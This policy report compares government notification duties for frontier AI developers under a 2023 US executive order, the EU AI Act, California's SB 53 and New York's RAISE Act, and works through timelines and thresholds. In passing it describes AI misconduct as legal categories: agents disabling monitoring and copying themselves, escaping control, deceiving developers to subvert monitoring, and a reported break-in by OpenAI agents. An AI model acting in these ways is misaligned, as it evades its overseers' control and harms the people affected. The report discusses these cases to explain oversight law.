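# Deadlines for AI developers to notify governments

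## The four laws and the parts of a reporting duty

Several governments have required the companies that build the most capable AI models to report certain events or plans to a public body within a fixed time. The notification deadline is the longest time a law allows between a defined starting point and the report. The trigger is the event or fact that creates the duty to report. The earliest of the four laws covered here, a United States executive order of October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. The other three are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The four laws differ in which companies they cover, what triggers a report, and how long companies have to make it.

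Officials want these notices because a developer knows things about its models that nobody outside the company can see. It runs the tests that show whether a model can help someone write malware or design a pathogen. It also holds the logs of what the model did, and may use the model inside the company (internal use) for months before the public hears of it. A ministry that relies on published documents learns only what the company chooses to publish, when it chooses to publish it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted on incident reporting in September 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust as reasons for reporting, and the draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) describes the purpose as an "early warning system".

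A warning to a government is useful only if it concerns a decision-relevant development, meaning an event or fact about AI that would change what the government does if it knew in time. One example is the theft of model weights, the numbers set by training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a government that hears quickly can have its counter-intelligence service investigate. Another is a model crossing a capability threshold, a level of dangerous skill that the developer defined beforehand, such as the ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Officials who knew of it could press for stricter safeguards before release. A third is AI taking over much of a developer's own research. This causes no immediate harm, but models may then improve faster than the government assumed when it planned its rules.

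Of these, only the theft has an obvious date. A crossed threshold is discovered when someone runs the test, which may be long after the model acquired the skill. AI takes over research gradually, so legislators who wanted to hear about it would have to choose, more or less arbitrarily, when the reporting period begins.

### Seven parts of one rule

A reporting duty has seven parts, though people usually describe it by just one, the time limit, such as 72 hours or 15 days. The data-breach notice in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018, shows all seven. Suppose intruders copied a hotel chain's guest database in March, and the chain's security staff confirmed the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday in June.

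- Who owes the report: the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the hotel chain. A contractor that runs the chain's servers has to tell the chain, not the authority.
- The trigger: a breach of security that destroys, alters or exposes personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
- The start of the clock: the moment the controller becomes aware of the breach, so the Monday in June and not the night in March.
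- The length: 72 hours where feasible, which gives the chain until Thursday at nine. If it writes later, it must give reasons.
- The content: the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records, a contact person, the likely consequences and the chain's countermeasures. The chain may send these in instalments.
- The recipient: the national data-protection authority.
- The consequence: what the authority can do with the report, for instance order the chain to warn its guests, and what the chain risks by keeping quiet, which is a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

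In this example the authority learns of the theft about three months after it happened, even though the chain has complied in full. Almost all of that delay came before the 72-hour period began, and the AI laws also differ from one another on when their deadlines start to run.

### Four laws and what they rest on

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about plans, security measures and test results, whether or not anything had gone wrong. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue such an order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. When the law firm Davis Polk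 described New York's act in 2026, it noted that no federal incident-reporting standard existed.

The EU AI Act is more firmly established. It is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state directly, and changing it requires agreement between the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It contains two separate incident duties, which are easy to confuse because both use the term "serious incident". The term roughly means an AI-related event that leads to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

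One duty, in Article 55, falls on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the act's name for the most capable ones. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The other, in Article 73, falls on providers of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's FAQ explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, a product that uses a large language model to rank job applicants is a system, and it is high-risk because employment is on the act's list of sensitive areas. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance covers Article 73 and expressly excludes the model duty.

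According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The year before, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown and to commission yearly outside audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a data policy think tank, calls SB 53 the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Developers send their reports to the California Governor's Office of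 Emergency Services (Cal OES).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer to settle. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the bill in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite parts of it in a follow-up bill, known as a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought most of the definitions into line with California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's 15 days. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are therefore unreliable on coverage and penalties.

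Both state laws face federal pressure. Trump issued Executive Order 14365 about a week before Hochul's first signature. According to Davis Polk, the order raised the prospect of lawsuits against states over their "most onerous and excessive" AI laws.

### Which companies fall in

Apart from Article 73, which depends on a system's purpose, the duties depend on how much computation went into a model, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which are smaller and would have fallen below the general one. California and New York both use 10^26. Under the EU act, a model above 10^25 is presumed to carry systemic risk.

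The gaps are easier to picture as computing time. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand chips running constantly at that speed would pass 10^23 operations in under three hours, 10^25 in twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months, though real training runs are slower.

In both states, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. A frontier developer is "large" if it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's comparison, points out that affiliates' revenue counts too, so a laboratory inside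 a big technology group is large even if it sells nothing itself.

A company's size affects which notices it must send. Only large developers must send regular summaries of the risks of internal use, but every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, the two states' term for four kinds of serious event. Davis Polk at one point describes New York's incident duty as one for "large developers", but its overview of the act applies the duty to all frontier developers, as do Wiley Rein and Morrison Foerster. The error may come from New York's penalties for failing to report an incident, which apply only to large developers.

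A few examples show whom each law covers. A start-up with rich investors and hardly any sales that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents in California and, from January, in New York if it develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly there. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations has no reporting duty in either state, but it is presumed to fall under the EU's model duty once it puts the model on the market there. New York exempts universities doing academic research, but California has no such exemption. SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California, so Morrison Foerster thinks it may reach developers elsewhere. Neither state law covers a bank that rents access to someone else's model or a ten-person firm that sells software for screening job applicants. Article 73 will apply to the software firm, though, because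 that duty has no size threshold.

The definition of a provider in Europe's act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers someone who develops a general-purpose model "and places it on the market". On that wording, a company that trained a very capable model and kept it for its own engineers would not be its provider. The state laws have no equivalent gap, since training alone makes a company a frontier developer.

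Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but unlike a model's capabilities, a developer can calculate it before training starts and so know whether the law will apply. As training methods improve, a later model below the threshold can match an earlier one above it. The EU act allows for this better than the other laws. A provider may argue that its model does not deserve the label despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model based on factors that can include autonomy and tool use. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it.

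### What the Omnibus did to Article 73

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act and postpones much of it. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, citing unfinished technical standards among its reasons. It is not obvious whether the postponement covers the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, and published accounts differ.

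Before the Omnibus, the incident duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus changes the timetable in Article 113, but the only high-risk provisions it delays are Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it is not among them. A law firm's client alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes 2 August 2026 as the start date for whatever the Omnibus did not delay, and on that reading the incident duty has already begun. The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the August 2026 date.

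The literal reading has little practical effect, though. Article 73 binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system has that legal status and nobody has to report. The Commission's timeline is consistent with this, although it does not name Article 73. For August 2026 it lists enforcement on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, and it puts the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explicitly gives the two later dates for the incident duty itself. Those dates are very probably right, although the Commission had still not issued its final guidance on Article 73 as of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's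 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Many systems will stay exempt from the duty even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the cut-off only if its design later changes significantly. If even one unit was sold before the cut-off, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

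The Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. Article 73 requires providers to report to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. But if one company or corporate group built both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system on top of it, the provider will now report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products under EU safety law. The change helps large developers, who will mostly deal with one office. It may also help regulators, because the Future of Privacy Forum found in July 2026 that only a limited number of member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was.

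None of this touches the duty in Article 55, so for a company that sells a frontier model in Europe the postponement changes little.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Companies developing models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 55) | Applies since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | AI Office |
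| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, whatever their size | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office where one group built both model and system |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Cal OES |
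| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York; academic research exempt | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

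## Notices owed before anything goes wrong

Developers owe governments some notices even when no accident has happened. A plan to train a model, an amount of computing power, or a calendar date can trigger one. Executive Order 14110 and the rule that officials drafted under it combined all three. The EU AI Act uses a computing threshold, and California uses calendar dates. A newer US executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it.

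### Reports to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The term meant a large general-purpose model that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be. These companies had to keep the government informed about:

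- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security that protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done about the findings.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The wording covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with a pathogen had nothing to report on that subject.

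Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. The interim definition was a set of machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Officials could learn from such a report that a company was able to train a frontier model before the company had decided which model to train.

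The order's 90-day deadline applied to the Commerce Department, which had until 28 January 2024 to start requiring reports. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", with no set number of days. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, was responsible for setting a specific deadline.

The Bureau met the 90-day limit with two days to spare. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2024), it collected information through a mandatory survey, issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later the White House announced, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that the government had compelled developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". The Bureau's notice does not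 give the number of recipients or their answers, which the Defense Production Act keeps confidential. The public record therefore shows that the government demanded and received reports before the revocation, but not whether officials acted on anything in them.

### The quarterly rule that stayed a proposal

A single survey goes out of date as soon as a company plans its next model. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing duty in its place. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required a company to email the Bureau on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months of that date. Companies would also have had to report new computing clusters above the size threshold.

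The email only had to identify the activity. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer, though it could have asked for more time to clarify. The proposal set no deadline for the Bureau to send its questions, so nobody could have known in advance when the details would arrive.

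The notices were due every three months and covered the next six, so officials would have heard about any run planned more than three months ahead before it began. A company that decided on a run and started it between two reporting dates could have gone almost a quarter without reporting it. Once a company had nothing more to report, it still had to confirm this in writing for seven quarters, so that officials could tell having nothing to report from failing to report.

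The required questions followed the order's list but added one item, which covered any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that concerned national security. The Bureau presented this item as part of the order's mandate, although the order's list of topics for developers stops at test results. The item would have let the Bureau ask how much a company was using its models to build the next ones, which nothing on the original list clearly covers.

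In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) saw this flexibility as a main reason to value the rule. Under the voluntary commitments of the time, companies decided what to share and when, whereas the rule carried possible civil and criminal penalties. He also thought the Bureau would learn from the answers which information was worth collecting.

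Companies had reservations about the schedule but did not oppose the notices in principle. Anthropic asked for notices twice a year and more time to answer, and OpenAI asked the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The work looks modest for companies of that size. The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

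The legal basis attracted more criticism. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence manufacturing. Bullock replied that the statute's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure and that presidents of both parties had long used it beyond military production. He conceded that officials had mostly used the information-gathering power for one-off studies of an industry. Collecting reports indefinitely would have been new.

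He expected a version of the rule to take effect soon unless the next administration scrapped it. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the underlying order about nine weeks later and, according to CIO Dive, called the reporting requirement overly burdensome. No final rule appears to have followed, so the quarterly notice never bound anyone. The January 2024 survey is the only collection under section 4.2(a) that the Bureau described.

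### Europe's two-week notice

The EU has a similar duty in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the AI Act as amended in July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". The condition is high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A provider can also argue in the notice that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the arguments, the obligations for systemic-risk models apply.

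A company can usually predict that a model will cross the threshold, because training such a model takes considerable planning and the company sets aside the computing power in advance, according to *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the act's explanatory text. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the notice to the planning phase for the same reason, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The two weeks should start when a company reserves chips for a run well above the threshold, possibly months before training begins.

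A provider could argue that it doesn't "know" a model will pass 10^25 until the model is close, because companies can cancel or shrink planned training runs. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, also lists an exclusion for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read alone, that exclusion would cover every model still in training, and nobody would owe the advance notice that Article 52 describes. The more sensible reading is that a company owes the early notice if it intends to sell the model in the EU, and otherwise owes nothing unless its plans change.

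The notice contains little about danger. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says it mainly gives the estimated amount of computing power and the method of calculating it. The AI Office depends on later documents for information about the model's abilities, and a voluntary code sets the timetable for those.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a safety and security chapter that sets out how a provider can show that it meets the act's obligations. A company that signs the chapter writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. It gives the AI Office access to the framework and any updates within five business days of confirming each. For each new model, it also writes a model report with the results of its risk assessment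 and its reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. The AI Office should have this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the company submits an interim report by then, it has up to 15 more business days to submit the full one.

Under the European timetable, officials may hear that a model is coming half a year before its release, but learn what it can do only on release day. Meta declined to sign the code, and companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way, without this timetable.

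### Summaries of internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires no notice of a training run, even though starting a large enough one brings a company under the law. The state begins to receive regular information only after the company has assessed the risks of using its models internally.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,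 or evading its developer's or user's control. For example, a developer might assess whether a coding agent with access to its servers could disable the monitoring and copy itself elsewhere. Developers file the summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the state restricts access to them.

Three months is the default, but a developer may follow "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES the schedule in writing. The legislature did not define "reasonable", and the provision does not require Cal OES to approve the schedule. A company could therefore choose to report once a year, though that choice could be challenged afterwards.

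The word "any" creates a second gap, because the developer must summarise the assessments it has made, but the statute sets no date by which it must assess a given model. The developer's published safety framework partly closes this gap. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally", and the company must comply with the framework. The company decides how many employees or agents make internal use extensive.

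Developers must also publish some information, which officials can read only when the public can. By the time a developer makes a new model available to outside users, it must publish a transparency report on its website. For a developer below the $500 million revenue threshold, the report covers matters such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, with no risk assessment. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

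New York has adopted the same approach. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to send regular summaries of internal-use risk to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Because the amended act is so similar to California's, most companies will probably prepare one summary and send it to both states. New York does not require advance notice of a training run either.

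### Early access under the order of June 2026

The federal government dropped its reporting requirement in January 2025 and returned to the subject 16 months later. CIO Dive attributes the reversal to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose capabilities forced the administration to reconsider the government's role in evaluating AI.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers of these models may give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered too long.

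Published accounts disagree about what the 30 days count back from. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes 30 days of access before the public gets the model. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes access for "up to 30 days" before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes the same wording. The second version is more likely to be accurate because it follows the order's phrasing. It also gives officials an earlier look whenever a company lets selected customers try a model before the general release. In either version, the framework envisages at most 30 days, so a company could offer a week.

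Officials get something better than any of the written notices, because they can test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. But the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The LessWrong commentary argues that the order is in effect a licensing requirement and that the leading laboratories will certainly take part. The commentary may be right about the leading laboratories, but a company that refuses, or comes forward two days before release, misses no legal deadline.

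Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models, with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing them or releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

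### One training run under each arrangement

Suppose a large American developer decides on 2 November 2026 to train a new model and reserves the chips the same day. Training starts on 11 January 2027 on a small part of the developer's hardware and later moves to the full cluster. The run passes 10^25 operations on 3 March and 10^26 on 29 March. After an internal risk assessment in late April, the company's engineers start using the finished model on 3 May. Trusted customers receive it on 2 August and the public, including in Europe, on 16 August.

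The first notice goes to the European Commission. If the company knew when it reserved the chips that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP, and already meant to sell it in Europe, the notice is due by 16 November 2026, eight weeks before training begins. If the deadline instead runs from when the model crosses the threshold, the notice is due four months later, by 17 March 2027. Which date applies depends on what counts as knowing.

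If the Commerce rule had taken effect as proposed, the company would have reported the run on 15 January, four days after it began. If the company had made its decision three weeks earlier, before the 15 October notice, it would have reported the run three months sooner. If the Bureau had sent its questions on 29 January, after the January report, it would have had answers about the security of the training run and the weights by 28 February. The finished model would not yet have been tested, so the Bureau would have had to ask for test results in a later round of questions.

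If the company reports at the end of each calendar quarter, California first receives information about the model in the summary due on 30 June, which covers the April assessment. By then the company has used the model internally for eight weeks. A company with a yearly schedule ending in December would send that summary more than four months after the public release. New York receives its summary at the same time if the company uses one calendar for both states.

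Under the June 2026 order, federal testers could have the model from 3 July, or from 17 July if the 30 days are counted back from public release. This applies only if the classified benchmark covers the model and the company takes part.

| Arrangement | First notice | What the government gets | Relative to internal use starting on 3 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 16 November 2026, or 17 March 2027 if the company waits for the crossing | Estimated computing power and how the company calculated it | 24 weeks before, or about 7 weeks before |
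| Executive Order 14110 with the 2024 proposal (hypothetical) | 15 January 2027 | Email identifying the run, then answers to questions | 15 weeks before |
| SB 53, quarterly schedule | 30 June 2027 | Summary of the internal-use risk assessment | 8 weeks after |
| RAISE Act, same calendar as California | 30 June 2027 | Summary of internal-use risk | 8 weeks after |
| Order of June 2026 (voluntary) | 3 July 2027 | Access to the model | About 9 weeks after |

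A developer with revenue below $500 million does not have to submit summaries in either state, so Californian officials would first read about the model in the transparency report, which is due by 2 August, when the trusted customers receive the model. If the large company had only ever let its own engineers use the model, the European notice would probably not be required either, and the state summaries would then be the only mandatory notice.

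The example also shows a trade-off between early and informed notice that no drafting can remove. In November nobody, including the developer, knows how capable the model will be. By July some people know, but they have been using the model since May.

### What computing power can and cannot stand in for

The early notices are possible only because computing power triggers them. People outside the company can also often check how much computing power it used. Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order relied on this when it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it can't tell from that whether the resulting model is good at finding software flaws.

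The evidence is mixed on whether the computing threshold separates worrying models from harmless ones. In 2024 the Bureau observed that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". That kept the cost of the rule low, but it also left out almost every model then in use, whatever its abilities. Biological models needed their own lower threshold because a small specialised model can be more dangerous in its field than a general one many times its size. The Bureau planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

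Even a perfectly chosen threshold for training compute would miss whether a company is automating its research, which is one of the things officials most need to know. Training compute measures how much computation went into making a model, but a company automates its research by running finished models. Thousands of copies could write most of the company's code without adding to the training total. The cluster reports under Biden's order would have shown that the hardware existed, but not whether the company was using it to serve customers, train a successor or run its own research.

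The June 2026 order replaces the compute trigger with a direct test of cyber skill. This is closer to what a security official wants to know, and it would catch a small model that turned out to be good at hacking. But testers need a working model, so the benchmark cannot identify one that is only planned. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer will also find it harder to work out beforehand whether its model is covered. The test does not measure whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

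Computing power therefore works reasonably well for deciding which companies officials should talk to and when to start, but it is a poor substitute for talking to them. The 2024 proposal reflected this better than Article 52 does. The Bureau would have used the threshold to find the company, then asked about security, test results and anything else it considered relevant. Under Article 52, the computing figure is most of what the Commission receives at first. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but this does not help much because officials need to have heard of a model from somewhere before they can use this power.

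## Which events must be reported

Companies must submit training notices and quarterly summaries even if nothing has gone wrong. They must file an incident report only when something has, and each law defines which events count. California and New York share one definition, the critical safety incident, and three of its four categories apply only after someone has been harmed. The EU's two duties cover serious incidents, which the AI Act defines differently. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed or drafted wider definitions that would have covered some events before any harm occurred, but none became the rule.

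### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, as the California Legislature enacted it, makes a developer report any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
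- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

All four apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California encourages developers to report comparable incidents with smaller models but does not require it, so a small model for designing proteins could contribute to a death without anyone having to report it.

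In this category, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only after someone uses the stolen copy in a way that contributes to an injury, and the developer learns of both the injury and the model's role in it. If thieves take a model in March and a buyer uses it in November to work out how to poison a neighbour, the theft becomes reportable in November at the earliest, and only if the developer can connect the poisoning to a model running on someone else's computers. One victim is enough, and the injury need not be severe. Financial loss of any size does not count.

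The catastrophe category uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as the internal-use summaries. The threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a hacking campaign that costs hospitals $2 billion, the damage still falls outside the definition because a human oversaw the conduct and the model stayed under its user's control. The legislature also excluded information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and losses in share value.

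It is unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, and an attack that could have killed hundreds kills ten people. On a loose reading, those deaths are harm from a risk that materialised. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) treat the category as requiring the full 50 casualties or $1 billion. Their reading fits the words better, because a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialised when there are ten.

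Neither the California act nor New York's defines "loss of control". The phrase presumably covers an agent that keeps running after its operators try to stop it, and perhaps one that leaves the environment where they confined it. Developers must report an incident under this category only if someone is physically injured. If an escaped agent stole $900 million without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it under this category or under the catastrophe category, which has a $1 billion threshold.

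Deception is the only category that must be reported even if nobody is harmed, and its other conditions are correspondingly strict. The model must deceive its developer, so a chatbot that lies to a customer does not qualify. The deception must also serve to get round controls or monitoring, so an agent that exaggerates its progress to look diligent does not qualify either. Deception during a test is exempt only if researchers designed the test to bring out this behaviour, such as by giving the model a staged chance to disable a monitor. The exemption does not cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skill.

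The last condition, that the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, is hard to apply because the statute sets no baseline for the increase. A developer might reach different answers depending on whether it compares the risk with its own estimate before the episode, the risk from its previous model, or the risk from other companies' models. Arnold and Llerena, who worked through the definition after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, consider this the most difficult element to satisfy. They add that deception is hard to establish if it depends on what an AI agent intended. In a December 2025 article on the law, CalMatters called loss of control and deception by a model "largely considered hypothetical", which may explain why legislators did not settle such questions.

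New York's final definition, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the follow-up bill that Hochul signed in March 2026, repeats the four categories and the test of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315 uses the identical definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. But a company in New York must report an incident that it reasonably believes has occurred, while California requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

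Both states also require a faster warning to police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this duty applies only to critical safety incidents, which weakens it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, illustrates the duty with a developer that detects that its model helped someone develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted text, a bioweapon that has not yet hurt anyone fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident, unless the model also deceived its developer. A developer would very probably call the police anyway, but the act does not clearly require it to.

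SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in its whistleblower provisions, which protect employees who work on the risk of such incidents. In that definition, the category for stolen weights includes property damage as well as injury, and the models can be of any size. The broader definition helps determine which employees are covered, but it does not expand what the company must report to the state.

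### Two European duties under one term

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident without any casualty threshold. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
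- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems. A single death is enough, and the system need not cause it directly. If diagnostic software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it chooses a fatal treatment, the software's provider must report it. A breach of fundamental rights requires no physical harm, so software that systematically marks down female job applicants could qualify. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair within a day may not qualify unless it also damages property or somebody's health.

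The European definition also excludes near misses. The Commission's 2021 proposal included incidents that "might have led" to the listed harms, but the final act covers only those that did.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. The act defines serious incidents for AI systems, however, and Article 55 does not specify how to apply that definition to a model, which may be part of thousands of systems built by other companies. Under the Code of Practice, companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to report when their model's involvement has led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the act's definition. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model even if no one was injured, including cases where someone steals its weights or the model copies them outside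 the developer's control.

It is less clear whether a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report stolen weights. It could argue that the theft is not a serious incident because theft alone causes none of the listed harms. The AI Office could answer that losing control of an asset worth billions is serious harm to property. The Code's list does not settle the question because the Code is voluntary, but officials would probably use it as a guide.

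### The wider definitions and why legislators narrowed them

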